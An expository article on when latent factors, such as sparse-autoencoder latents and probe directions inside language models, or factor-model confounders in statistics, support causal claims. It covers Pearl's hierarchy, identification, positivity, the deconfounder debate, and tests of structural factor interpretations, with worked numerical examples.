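# When latent factors found in a model's activations can support causal claims about its behavior

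## Activations, latent factors and causal claims

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. In much of the research on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes many texts. They find a quantity in those numbers that rises and falls with some behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, and conclude that the quantity causes the behavior. This quantity is a latent factor, or latent, which means that researchers infer it from what they recorded instead of recording it directly. Psychologists similarly infer general intelligence from test scores, and statisticians have long argued over when such a factor may count as a cause.

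An engineer who suppresses a latent that causes refusals will change how often the model refuses. If the latent only accompanies refusals, suppressing it may change nothing, or may change something the engineer didn't check.

### What researchers record

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. H stands for the activations at all positions of one layer. The later layers compute the output from H, so the output is a function F(H), such as the log-probability that the model gives to a particular next token.

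Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the example activation x = (2, 1, 3) has only three. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space, and the score of x along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score of x along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Many researchers suspect that models store concepts along directions, so a score like this might track how positive a text is or how harmful a request is.

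A probe is a small model, usually linear, fitted to labeled data to find such a direction. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The researcher runs the language model on texts already labeled positive or negative, saves the layer-12 activation x for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the logistic function of w·x + b is near one for positive texts and near zero for negative ones. If the probe then classifies 92% of new texts correctly, sentiment is decodable from layer 12. For a continuous target, the probe omits the logistic function and predicts the target as a weighted sum plus a constant, which is the definition in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). In both cases, fitting the probe does not change the language model.

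Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a separate model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is never negative and is zero for most i, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the SAE error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. The dictionaries are large. For the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 directions for every entry in the activation. In the toy case, an SAE might assign f₁ = 2 to v₁ and f₂ = 3 to v₂ = (0, 0, 1), with b = (0.5, −0.5, 0). The weighted directions and b add up to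 (1.7, 1.1, 3), leaving an error term of (0.3, −0.1, 0).

The coefficient fᵢ and the score along a probe's direction are both latents. If we ignore the constant and the error term, a probe's score w·x is roughly the sum of fᵢ(x) × (w·vᵢ) over the dictionary, so one probe can mix many SAE latents. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this relation to find which SAE latents a given probe draws on. The SAE's latents have no special status either, because several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

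### What researchers change

A network is a program, so a researcher can also pause it partway through a run, change an activation, and let the later layers compute as usual from the new value. This change is called an intervention. Most work on latents uses one of the following interventions, shown here on the activation (2, 1, 3) with the SAE error term left in place.

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation: adding 5 × v₁ gives (5, 5, 3).
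- Ablation removes a component: v₁ contributes 2 × v₁ = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting that gives (0.8, −0.6, 3).
- Patching replaces a component with its value from another run: if f₁ was 4 on some other prompt, putting 4 in place of 2 gives (3.2, 2.6, 3).

Mean-ablation, a common variant, sets the latent to its average value instead of zero. In one example of patching, Marks and colleagues run a model on the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", copy an activation from the plural run into the singular one, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" toward "are".

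Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write any such edit as Δ(H). Its effect on one prompt is F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H). Steering applies the same Δ to every prompt, while the Δ of an ablation depends on the prompt. If a latent is already zero on a prompt, ablating it has no effect, but steering along its direction may have a large one. A latent's effect is therefore defined only for a specified edit.

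### Three claims about one latent

Suppose an SAE latent tends to be high when a model refuses a request. A researcher could make three claims about it, one for each rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", a hierarchy of questions.

| Rung | Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The latent predicts F(H). | Record activations and outputs on many prompts. |
| Intervention | Changing the latent changes F(H), on average over prompts. | Edit the latent on many prompts and compare outputs. |
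| Counterfactual | On this prompt, F(H) would have differed had the latent differed. | Rerun this prompt with the edit and everything else fixed. |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three rungs with medical questions: what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that cured this one. The first rung, association, concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to occur. The second, intervention, concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one.

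Two variables can be associated even when setting one has no effect on the other. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the variables are the sum and the difference of two dice. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show 1. But if a player writes "2" on the scorecard regardless of the roll, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six. A probe's score and a model's output can be related in the same way, because both follow from the same prompt and overwriting one may not change the other.

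The gap also appears in real models. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked SAE latents by a statistical measure of how much each one mattered to the answer, computed only from recorded activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this prompt after finishing their main analysis, so the example shows that a ranking based on recorded data can disagree with the effects of ablation, but not how often this happens.

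Intervention falls short of the counterfactual for a different reason. Suppose ablating a latent raises the output by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average effect is zero, which doesn't show how the ablation affects a particular prompt. In medicine, this gap usually can't be closed. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, imagine a patient, Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed him depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

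Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps exist for almost every system of causal mechanisms, so that even complete data from one rung leave some questions on the next rung open. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution would be an exception with probability zero. The theorem applies to scientists who see only the data that a system produces. If they know the mechanisms, as in parts of physics, they can simulate them to answer any causal question.

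A neural network is largely such a case for questions that mention only activations and outputs. F is a fixed function, so rerunning a prompt with an edit reveals the individual effect that nobody could observe for Zeus. When the output is generated text, models usually choose words partly at random, so a true counterfactual has to reuse the random draws behind the original text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring those draws. According to *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), the philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the distinction between intervention and counterfactual was never justified. The distinction does become small in a system that one can rerun at will.

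Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable, because patching an activation does not by itself specify what else should stay fixed. The two positions are closer than they seem. Rerunning the model can show what a specified edit would have done on a specified prompt, but not what the model would have done "had it not recognized the request as harmful", because many different edits could represent that change. Published claims often fail to distinguish these two kinds of counterfactual, and in a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, about half of the claims examined could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their evidence supported.

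### When data can settle the question

We can know which rung a question belongs on without knowing whether the available evidence is enough to answer it. Statisticians have terms for this problem, which are easiest to learn from an example outside neural networks. Hernán and Robins describe twenty heart patients, thirteen of whom received a transplant. Seven of the thirteen died, as did three of the seven who did not receive one.

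The *estimand* is the exact quantity a claim is about. Here it is the share of patients who would die if everyone received a transplant, minus the share who would die if nobody did. The estimand is distinct from the procedure for calculating it. One obvious procedure subtracts 3/7 from 7/13 and gives a difference of 11 percentage points, which makes transplants appear to cause deaths.

The doctors, though, had given the sickest patients priority for the scarce hearts. Nine of the thirteen transplant patients were in critical condition, compared with three of the other seven patients. Severity is a *confounder*: it affects both who receives a transplant and who dies, which makes the two correlated even if neither causes the other. We can adjust for severity by comparing patients in similar condition. Among critical patients, two thirds died with a transplant and two thirds without; among the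 rest, a quarter died in both groups. The 11-point difference therefore disappears after adjusting for severity.

That comparison works only because the data include patients with and without a transplant at both levels of severity. In general, every value of the cause has to occur at every value of the variables adjusted for, a condition called *positivity*, or overlap. If every critical patient had received a transplant, the records would contain no information about how critical patients fare without one.

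It also works only if severity is the sole confounder. Suppose the doctors also preferred nonsmokers, and nobody recorded who smoked. The transplant patients would then have been more likely to survive even without the operation, so equal death rates would mean that the operation does harm. An estimand is *identified* when only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions. That severity is the only confounder is such an assumption, and checking the records cannot confirm it, because they may omit another confounder.

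Without that assumption, we can only narrow the effect to an *identified set*, which contains all the values that the data and the remaining assumptions allow. Here we can find it by counting, if we take the recorded outcomes at face value and assume nothing about how the doctors chose whom to treat. If all twenty patients had received a transplant, the seven transplant patients who died would still have died, and up to seven others could have, so the total would be between 7 and 14 deaths. If none had received one, the total would be between 3 and 16. Transplants could therefore have lowered the death rate by as much as 45 percentage points or raised it by as much as 55. Work on bounds, such as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), treats such ranges as useful answers when full identification isn't possible, though this one doesn't even show whether transplants prevent or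 cause deaths overall.

More patients would not narrow the range from −45 to +55. Hernán and Robins ask readers to suppose that each of the twenty patients represents a billion identical people, which leaves the fractions, and therefore the range, unchanged.

Having too little data is a separate problem from confounding. Hernán and Robins also describe an investigator who tests whether pedestrians look up at the sky when she does, and who decides at random when to look up. Randomization prevents confounding, so the effect is identified. But she has only two pedestrians in each group, and one of the two she looks up in front of happens to be blind. A few hundred more pedestrians would solve this problem. In the transplant study, the 95% confidence interval around the death rate of 7 in 13 runs from 27% to 81%, and it would also narrow with more patients. But the interval measures only chance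 error, so if confounding remains, a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias.

### The same problems inside a network

In a language model, the prompt can confound the relationship between a latent and the output because it determines both. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe may predict refusals accurately because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both the probed activation and the refusal. Editing the activation directly breaks the link between that concept and the activation, as an investigator's coin flip does in a randomized experiment, because the edit now sets the activation's value instead of the prompt.

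Positivity fails in a less familiar way. Suppose activations have only two entries, which are equal on every natural prompt, and the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rule F = 2x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁) fits these data for any number c, with c = 0 giving F = 2x₁ and c = 1 giving F = x₁ + x₂. Steering by adding 1 to the second entry alone changes the output by c. The data don't constrain c, so the identified set for the effect is the entire number line, and more prompts with equal entries would not narrow it.

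Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a broad class of possible functions F, no statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect if the average edit moves activations in a way that no combination of differences between natural activations can reproduce. In their own tests, they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. Part of this gap comes from having too few prompts, since a larger sample would span more dimensions. Strictly speaking, non-identification refers only to the part of the edit that no natural prompts would ever cover.

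Someone with access to the network can get around both. In the toy example, the derivative of F with respect to the second entry is c, and one backward pass computes it, just as it computes gradients in training. If an edit is too large for a derivative to describe, the researcher can make the edit and observe its effect. Social scientists have nothing comparable, and being able to measure effects this way removes much of what makes their causal questions hard.

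Intervening on a model's activations shows how a particular edit changes a particular output, but claims about latents usually go further. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists assumptions behind such claims that mostly go unstated: that a patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, that an SAE's directions are the model's own units and not an arbitrary rotation of them, and that an ablation removes everything the model holds about a concept. An edit can succeed even if any one of these assumptions is false. What must a researcher assume about a network, or do to it, to show that a latent causes a behavior and does not just occur with it?

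## Why a factor model of many causes does not identify their effects

Researchers who can edit a network can cut the link between a confounder and an activation. Geneticists, doctors and political scientists usually can't do this to the people they study, so many of them try to infer an unmeasured confounder from correlations among the variables they measured. Yixin Wang and David Blei generalized this practice into a method called the deconfounder, which set off a dispute that ran through 2019 and 2020. The latent factor in their method stands in for a confounder, whereas interpretability researchers usually treat a latent as the cause. Both approaches infer a hidden variable from the joint distribution of many measurements and then give it a causal role.

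### From correlated causes to a substitute confounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) introduces the deconfounder with the example of a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. The causes A = (A₁, …, Aₘ) record which of m actors appear in a film, and the outcome Y is the film's revenue on a log scale. Genre is a confounder because action films cast certain actors and also tend to earn more than comedies. If the producer had recorded genre, she could compare films within each genre. The deconfounder is a three-step method for a producer who has only the casts and the revenues.

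1. She fits a factor model to the casts, ignoring revenue. In a factor model, each film has a hidden variable Z, and among films with the same Z the causes are independent of one another.
2. She estimates Z for each film from its cast. This estimate is the substitute confounder.
3. She models Y as a function of A and Z, and then averages over Z as if it were a measured confounder:

$$E[Y \mid do(A=a)] = E_Z\big[\,E[Y \mid A=a, Z]\,\big]$$

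The last step follows by contradiction. Suppose that Z makes the causes independent, but some other hidden variable affects two or more causes as well as the outcome. Those causes would stay correlated even among films with the same Z, which contradicts the independence. So Z must capture every confounder that several causes share. A confounder that affects only one cause doesn't make the causes correlated, so Wang and Blei have to assume that there isn't one. They also assume positivity, and that one film's cast doesn't affect another film's revenue.

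Wang and Blei's deconfounder replaces the uncheckable assumption that nobody missed any confounder with a weaker one, that no unmeasured confounder affects only one of the causes. It also relies on a factor model, which the analyst can test by hiding some of the causes and seeing how well the model predicts them from the others, so the exchange looks like a good one. In one trial, Wang and Blei took marital status and smoking exposure from a survey of 9,708 Americans and simulated medical expenses. They built in the age at which each person last smoked as a confounder, then withheld it. The squared bias of the estimated effects was 0.242 without any adjustment, 0.116 with the best version of the deconfounder, and 0.051 with adjustment for the withheld variable itself.

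### One set of data, many possible effects

Alexander D'Amour of Google showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, starts with a case in which every relationship is linear and all the noise is Gaussian:

$$A_j = \alpha U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = \beta(A_1 + \dots + A_m) + \gamma U + \text{noise}$$

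In this example, each of four causes has loading α = 1 on the true confounder U. Each cause has effect β = 0.25 on the outcome Y, and U has effect γ = 1 on Y. U and the noise in each cause have variance 1, and the noise in Y has variance 2.

Each cause then has variance 2, and any two causes have covariance 1. The covariance of one cause with the sum of all four is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so each cause's covariance with Y is 0.25 × 5 from the causes plus 1 from the confounder, or 2.25. The variance of Y is 6.25. A researcher who cannot observe U can learn only these numbers, because in a Gaussian model with known means the variances and covariances determine the entire distribution.

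Now multiply the loadings by a number c and divide the variance of U by c². The covariances among the causes stay the same, since the two changes cancel. D'Amour proved that the covariances with Y also stay the same if β moves by the right amount, which in this example gives

$$\beta(c) = 0.25 + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

and if the outcome noise changes to make up the difference.

| | True model | c = 0.4 | c = 2 |
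|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of each cause | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Variance of the confounder | 1 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the outcome noise | 2 | 0.95 | 2.15 |
| **Effect of each cause on Y** | **0.25** | **−0.05** | **0.35** |
| Covariance of two causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of each cause with Y | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Variance of Y | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

All three models make the causes independent given the factor and fit perfectly. In one of them, the causes slightly lower the outcome.

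Setting the hidden variable's variance to 1 fixes its scale, which is only a convention, but does not identify β. With that convention, the loadings are 1 in every column and the effect of the confounder is 1, 2.5 or 0.5. The three models then give the same description of the causes but different values of β. The data do not determine how the covariance of 2.25 divides between the causes and the confounder. The split is 1.25 and 1 in the true model, −0.25 and 2.5 for c = 0.4, and 1.75 and 0.5 for c = 2.

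Let g be the direct change in Y from a one-standard-deviation rise in the confounder. The covariance equation gives β = (2.25 − g)/5, and the variance of the outcome noise is 2.2 − 0.2g². This variance must be positive, so g must lie between −3.32 and 3.32. The identified set for β therefore runs from −0.21 to 1.11.

Measuring more causes does not necessarily narrow this range. D'Amour considers problems with a growing number of causes, m, in which the loadings and the effects both shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so that the variance of Y stays stable. With 400 causes instead of four, each loading would be 0.1, each true effect would be 0.025, and the identified set would run from −0.021 to 0.111, which is exactly as wide relative to the true effect as before.

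### When the data determine the factor

For some kinds of data, such as data with a binary confounder and three or more binary causes, only one factor model fits. D'Amour uses this case to show that even a unique factor model isn't enough to identify the causes' effects. The example has six binary causes, a binary outcome, and a confounder U that equals 1 for 30% of the units.

Consider all the units with one particular pattern of causes, a. The factor model determines u, the share of them with U = 1, and the data show y, the share with Y = 1. To apply the adjustment formula, we also need to know how often the two occur together. Call that share q. Nobody observes U, so q could be any number that is compatible with the two shares:

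$$\max(0,\; u+y-1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(u, y)$$

Each choice of q gives a different answer to the causal question:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(a)) = 0.7\,\frac{y-q}{1-u} + 0.3\,\frac{q}{u}$$

Suppose u = 0.6 and y = 0.5. Then q can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. As q rises across that range, the probability of Y = 1 if someone set the causes to a falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The observed value of 0.5 is in the middle, and it would be correct if U and Y were unrelated among these units, but we can't tell from the data whether they are.

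A statistical program will still return a single estimate. D'Amour fitted the binary model to 15,000 simulated units and added a weak penalty of the kind analysts routinely use to stabilize estimates. By changing the value the penalty favored, he could move the estimate to any point within the range.

The range arises because the causes leave some doubt about U. As the number of causes grows, the proportion that equal 1 settles near one value for units with U = 0 and near another for units with U = 1, so with enough causes a researcher can infer U from them almost without error. Wang and Blei rely on this situation, in which they say the causes *pinpoint* the factor.

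However, positivity fails when the causes pinpoint U. Positivity requires every pattern of causes to occur at both values of U. If a rule accurately recovers U from the causes, units with U = 1 almost always have a pattern that the rule assigns to U = 1, and units with U = 0 almost never do. The violation gets worse as the rule gets more accurate. The same argument applies to a factor with more than two values.

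In the binary example, if a pattern of causes occurs only when U = 1, we can't learn from the data what the same causes would do when U = 0. If half the units with this pattern have Y = 1, the adjustment formula gives 0.3 × 0.5 plus 0.7 times an unknown probability, so the answer lies between 0.15 and 0.85, a wider range than the 0.25 to 0.75 we found when U was uncertain. Sparse autoencoders always have this problem because they compute their latents from the activation, so the same recorded activation never occurs with two different values of a latent.

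D'Amour combined the two cases into a general theorem. If the factor model is unique and we assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the causes and the confounder, the effects of the causes are not identified, except in the trivial case where there was no confounding to remove and setting the causes has the same result as observing them. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, attributes this to using the same causes both as measurements of the confounder and as the treatments under study. A poor measurement leaves the confounder's relationship with the outcome undetermined, while a perfect one means that the causes can no longer vary independently of the confounder.

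### Which assumptions make the substitute valid

D'Amour's results leave open whether Z at least captures the shared confounding, as the proof by contradiction seemed to show. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) argue in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* that it need not. Let W be the outcome that a unit would have under some fixed setting of the causes. Adjusting for Z removes confounding only if, among units with the same Z, the causes taken together carry no information about W. The factor model guarantees only that, among those units, the causes carry no information about each other.

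Their simplest counterexample has two causes, A₁ and A₂, which are independent fair coin flips, and a confounder W, which is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Because the causes are independent, a factor model with a meaningless Z, such as a third coin flip, fits perfectly. Knowing one cause doesn't help predict W, so the example also satisfies the assumption about single-cause confounders, which Wang and Blei stated for one cause at a time. Yet the two causes together determine W completely, so the confounding is as severe as it can be. The same failure occurs in another version, where the causes are dependent but become independent conditional on Z.

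The earlier *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2019) raised a more practical problem, which is that the method fails if some causes affect others. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Imai and Jiang, 2019) gives an example from film. Casting Sean Connery as James Bond may influence who plays Bond's superior, M. To make the two casting decisions independent, Z would have to capture whatever links them, and adjusting for that link could remove part of Connery's effect on revenue.

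Wang and Blei answered by restating their theory in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020). The restated theory rests on two assumptions, the first of which they credit to Imai and Jiang.

- **No unobserved single-cause confounders.** There is a variable U that makes all the causes independent, contains no more information than it needs to do so, and does not fix any cause exactly. Together with the measured covariates, it removes all confounding for the causes jointly.
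- **Pinpointing.** Every variable that separates the causes in this way is one and the same exact function of them.

Under these assumptions, some separating variable removes the confounding and only one separating variable exists, so a researcher who finds one with a factor model has found the one that removes the confounding. The coin examples violate the pinpointing assumption, because nobody can compute a third coin's value from the other two.

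In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues conceded that the two assumptions suffice for a factor model to control for confounding, calling this claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial". But they added that the new assumptions make the original theorems harder to save. The adjustment formula requires E[Y | A = a, Z = z] for every value z that Z takes in the population. If Z is a function of A, only one value of z can go with a given a. For every other value, the formula requires a quantity such as E[Y | A = 1, A² = 10], which is meaningless because no unit can have A = 1 and A² = 10.

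If Z estimates a separate variable U, we can ask about a unit with the same causes and a different U, and a parametric model could extrapolate to such units even if the data contain none. If Z is instead defined as a function of the causes, two units with the same causes must have the same Z, so there is nothing to extrapolate to. Wang and Blei had themselves noted that a pinpointed Z violates overlap for the full set of causes, and that their identification theorems therefore need further technical assumptions. So the two sides ended up closer than their language suggests. Both accept that a pinpointed factor can remove confounding, but that this alone does not identify the effects of all the causes.

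Some narrower questions can still be answered. Comparing two casts that have the same Z requires no impossible combination. D'Amour found this the more promising use of the method. A researcher would fit a factor model to find which comparisons are free of shared confounding, and accept that there might be none. Even this depends on testing whether many causes are independent given Z, and such tests often have little power to detect dependence.

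### What plain regression already achieves

If the substitute confounder Z is a function of the causes A, then a regression that includes all the causes already contains Z, so E[Y | A, Z] = E[Y | A]. Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) based their critique on this observation in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. In a linear model, Z is a weighted sum of the causes, so an ordinary regression on both A and Z has no unique solution. The deconfounder studies avoided this problem by penalizing the coefficients or by adding random noise to Z.

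Grimmer and colleagues therefore compared the deconfounder with naive regression, which regresses the outcome on the causes and ignores confounding. In the example with four causes, naive regression gives 0.45 for each effect, but the true value is 0.25. With m causes that all have a loading of 1, the bias is 1/(m + 1), so it falls from 0.2 with four causes to 0.01 with 99. They proved that the bias disappears if each confounder affects more and more causes, strongly enough that the sum of its squared loadings grows without limit. Pinpointing requires this condition too. Whenever the deconfounder gives the right answer in the limit, a sufficiently flexible naive regression does as well. For any finite number of causes, the deconfounder remains biased across a broad class of models.

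This is consistent with D'Amour's example with 400 causes, because the loadings there shrink as causes are added and the sum of their squares stays at 4.

The guarantee also covers only the effects of a limited number of causes. In the example, naive regression overstates the effect of each cause by 1/(m + 1). When we estimate the effect of raising all m causes by one unit together, these errors add up to m/(m + 1). As m grows, the error for each cause shrinks, but the error for the joint change approaches 1, the entire effect of the confounder.

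A variant popular in genetics adjusts for the substitute confounder but includes only a few of the causes in the regression. This avoids the duplication but requires strong assumptions about the effects of the omitted causes. In a simulation where every true effect was 10, the variant's average error stayed at 10 as the number of causes rose from 3 to 200, while the error of naive regression fell from 0.333 to 0.011. Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither the deconfounder nor naive regression reliably outperformed the other.

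They then returned to the film data, which cover 901 actors and 2,828 films. The deconfounder ranks Stan Lee, the comic-book writer who makes brief cameos in films based on his characters, as the most valuable actor. It estimates that his 200 seconds on screen in Marvel's films multiplied their revenue by about nine, for a total of 15.5 billion dollars. Naive regression gives almost the same figure. When Grimmer and colleagues refitted the factor model instead of using Wang and Blei's saved version, Courteney Cox ranked first, with an estimated fifteenfold increase.

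Adjusting for each film's budget removes Lee from the top five. A large budget pays for many well-known actors and also raises revenue, so it is the kind of shared confounder the substitute should have captured. One strange estimate can't refute a theorem, and the film data don't meet the theorem's conditions, since casts are small and actors influence who else joins. But the factor model gave no indication of this. In a separate simulation, Grimmer and colleagues found that the predictive check on held-out causes doesn't reliably indicate when the deconfounder will work.

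### What can fill the gap

One way to supply the missing information is to measure a proxy variable, which the confounder affects but which has no causal link to the causes or the outcome. Suppose that in the example with four causes we also measure N, which equals U plus some noise. The true model implies a covariance of 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2 between N and Y. The model with c = 0.4 implies 2.3, and the model with c = 2 implies 1.9, so the three models that fitted equally well now predict different values. Measuring N adds the equation 4β + g = 2 to the existing equation 5β + g = 2.25, and the only solution to both is β = 0.25 and g = 1.

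All of this assumes that N has no effect of its own on Y. If it had one, there would be a third unknown, and the effects would again be unidentified. When linearity is not assumed, D'Amour recommends two proxies, one independent of the causes and the other independent of the outcome, both given the confounder. With two such proxies in the simulated binary data, the weak penalty no longer had much influence, but the estimates varied considerably between samples.

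*Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) uses some of the causes as proxies for the confounder. Its result requires that some function of the causes have no effect on the outcome, though the researcher doesn't need to know which function. In a genetic study, it would help if at least two of the measured genes had no effect on the outcome. The result also requires that different values of the proxies correspond to sufficiently different distributions of the confounder. It covers interventions on some of the causes, but not on all of them at once.

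Assuming a particular form for the relationships can also identify the effects. Imai and Jiang assume that the outcome is a sum of separate contributions from each cause and from the confounder. If the effects are linear, these contributions can be separated when the expected value of the confounder, given the causes, is not a linear function of the causes. The Gaussian example does not meet this condition, because the expected value of U given the causes is (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)/5. With a binary confounder and three binary causes, the expected value is usually a nonlinear function of the causes, and when it is, the effects are identified.

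But the regression attributes the linear part of the relationship to the causes and uses the nonlinear part to find the confounder. If the causes have slightly nonlinear effects of their own, the answer will be wrong, and the data may not reveal the error. D'Amour warns more generally that when an effect is identified only through the form of a model, the data cannot test some of the assumptions that determine the answer.

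The remaining option is sensitivity analysis, which means to report the whole range and work out what it would take to narrow it. In the Gaussian example, β = (2.25 − g)/5, so the causes raise the outcome if g is below 2.25. Since the standard deviation of Y is 2.5, anyone claiming a positive effect has to argue that a one-standard-deviation change in the confounder moves the outcome by less than 0.9 standard deviations. An expert on the subject might well be able to defend that. The conclusion is weaker than a single number, but readers can see exactly which assumption it depends on.

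### Sparse autoencoders as adjustment variables

The same difficulty has reappeared with interpretability tools. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) study causal questions in which the confounder is part of a text. For example, a bill's content may affect both how the media cover it and how many legislators vote for it. Zhong et al. convert each text into a vector with a pretrained model, train an SAE with 128 latents on these vectors, and adjust for the latents.

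One of their methods is matching. They sort the values of each latent into a few bins, compare treated and untreated texts that fall into the same bins on every latent, and discard any text without a counterpart. They do this once with all 128 latents and once with only those that a statistical test selects as useful for predicting treatment. They simulate treatments and outcomes for real newsgroup posts and European laws so that they know the true effect, which they set to 2. They run 100 simulations for each kind of confounder.

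| Hidden confounder | Bias without adjustment | Bias, all latents | Treated texts kept | Bias, selected latents | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post is about computers | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.29% | 0.031 | 15.25% |
| Post is about religion | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.40% | 0.039 | 81.56% |
| Post's topic, out of three | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.30% | 0.027 | 4.77% |
| Five overlapping labels on laws | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.25% | 0.031 | 0.42% |

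Matching on the latents removes most of the bias, but in every row, matching on the full set finds a counterpart for fewer than one treated text in 200. Double machine learning instead keeps all the texts and fits models of the treatment and the outcome. For the laws, it left a bias of 0.132, and none of its 100 confidence intervals contained the true effect.

Positivity fails here for a different reason than in the deconfounder. The latents describe the text and are not a function of the treatment. In the simulations, every text had between a 50% and an 88% chance of being treated, so there was plenty of overlap with respect to the actual confounder. Matches ran out because 128 latents divide the texts much more finely than the confounder does. A larger collection of texts would help with this problem, but not with a pinpointed factor.

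Zhong and colleagues describe a tradeoff between keeping enough latents to capture the confounder and keeping few enough to find matches. For posts about religion, selecting latents raised the share of treated texts with a match from 0.4% to 82%. It also made the bias six times larger, and the share of confidence intervals that contained the true effect fell from 92% to 70%.

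## Whether a latent factor or the activations beneath it do the causing

The deconfounder treats the measured variables as causes and the factor as a confounder. Psychologists who use factor models usually assume instead that the factor is the cause and the measured variables are only signs of it. An interpretability researcher who says that a latent causes refusals assumes much the same about activations. In both fields, a good model fit is not enough to establish this assumption.

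### Two readings of a factor model

The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a questionnaire with five items, among them "I am satisfied with my life". People rate each item from 1 to 7, and researchers usually add up the ratings. The answers correlate strongly, and a model with a single factor fits them well:

$$X_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Xᵢ is the standardized answer to item i, η is the latent "life satisfaction", λᵢ is the item's loading, and εᵢ is noise. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, call this the basic factor model. It describes only how the answers vary together. The structural reading adds the causal claim that the items have no effects of their own and that anything affecting them does so through η.

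The example with four causes from the previous section shows why a good fit can't support the structural reading. Each of the four variables has a loading of 1 and a covariance of 2.25 with the outcome. A model in which the factor has an effect of 2.25 on the outcome and the variables have none gives the right covariances. So does a model in which the factor has no effect and each variable has an effect of 0.45, the figure that naive regression gave. If the variance of the outcome noise is 1.19 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, both models imply the same distribution for everything a researcher can measure. Yet a drug that changed only one of the variables would affect the outcome in the second case and not in the first.

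### A test of the structural reading

The structural reading does have a consequence that data can contradict. Let Z be any other variable, such as whether a person dies within four years. If the items are connected to Z only through η, then Z carries no further information about the answers once we know η. The average answer to item i in each group is therefore λᵢ times the group's average η, and subtracting one group from the other gives

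$$\frac{E[X_i \mid Z=1] - E[X_i \mid Z=0]}{\lambda_i} = E[\eta \mid Z=1] - E[\eta \mid Z=0]$$

The right-hand side is the same for every item, so the left-hand side must be too. Suppose two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. If the people who died scored 0.24 lower on the first item, they should have scored 0.12 lower on the second. In a large sample, a gap of only 0.02 on the second item would count against the structural reading.

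The test doesn't require adjusting for confounders. If age affects both life satisfaction and mortality, for example, the association it creates still passes through η and must be proportional to the loadings.

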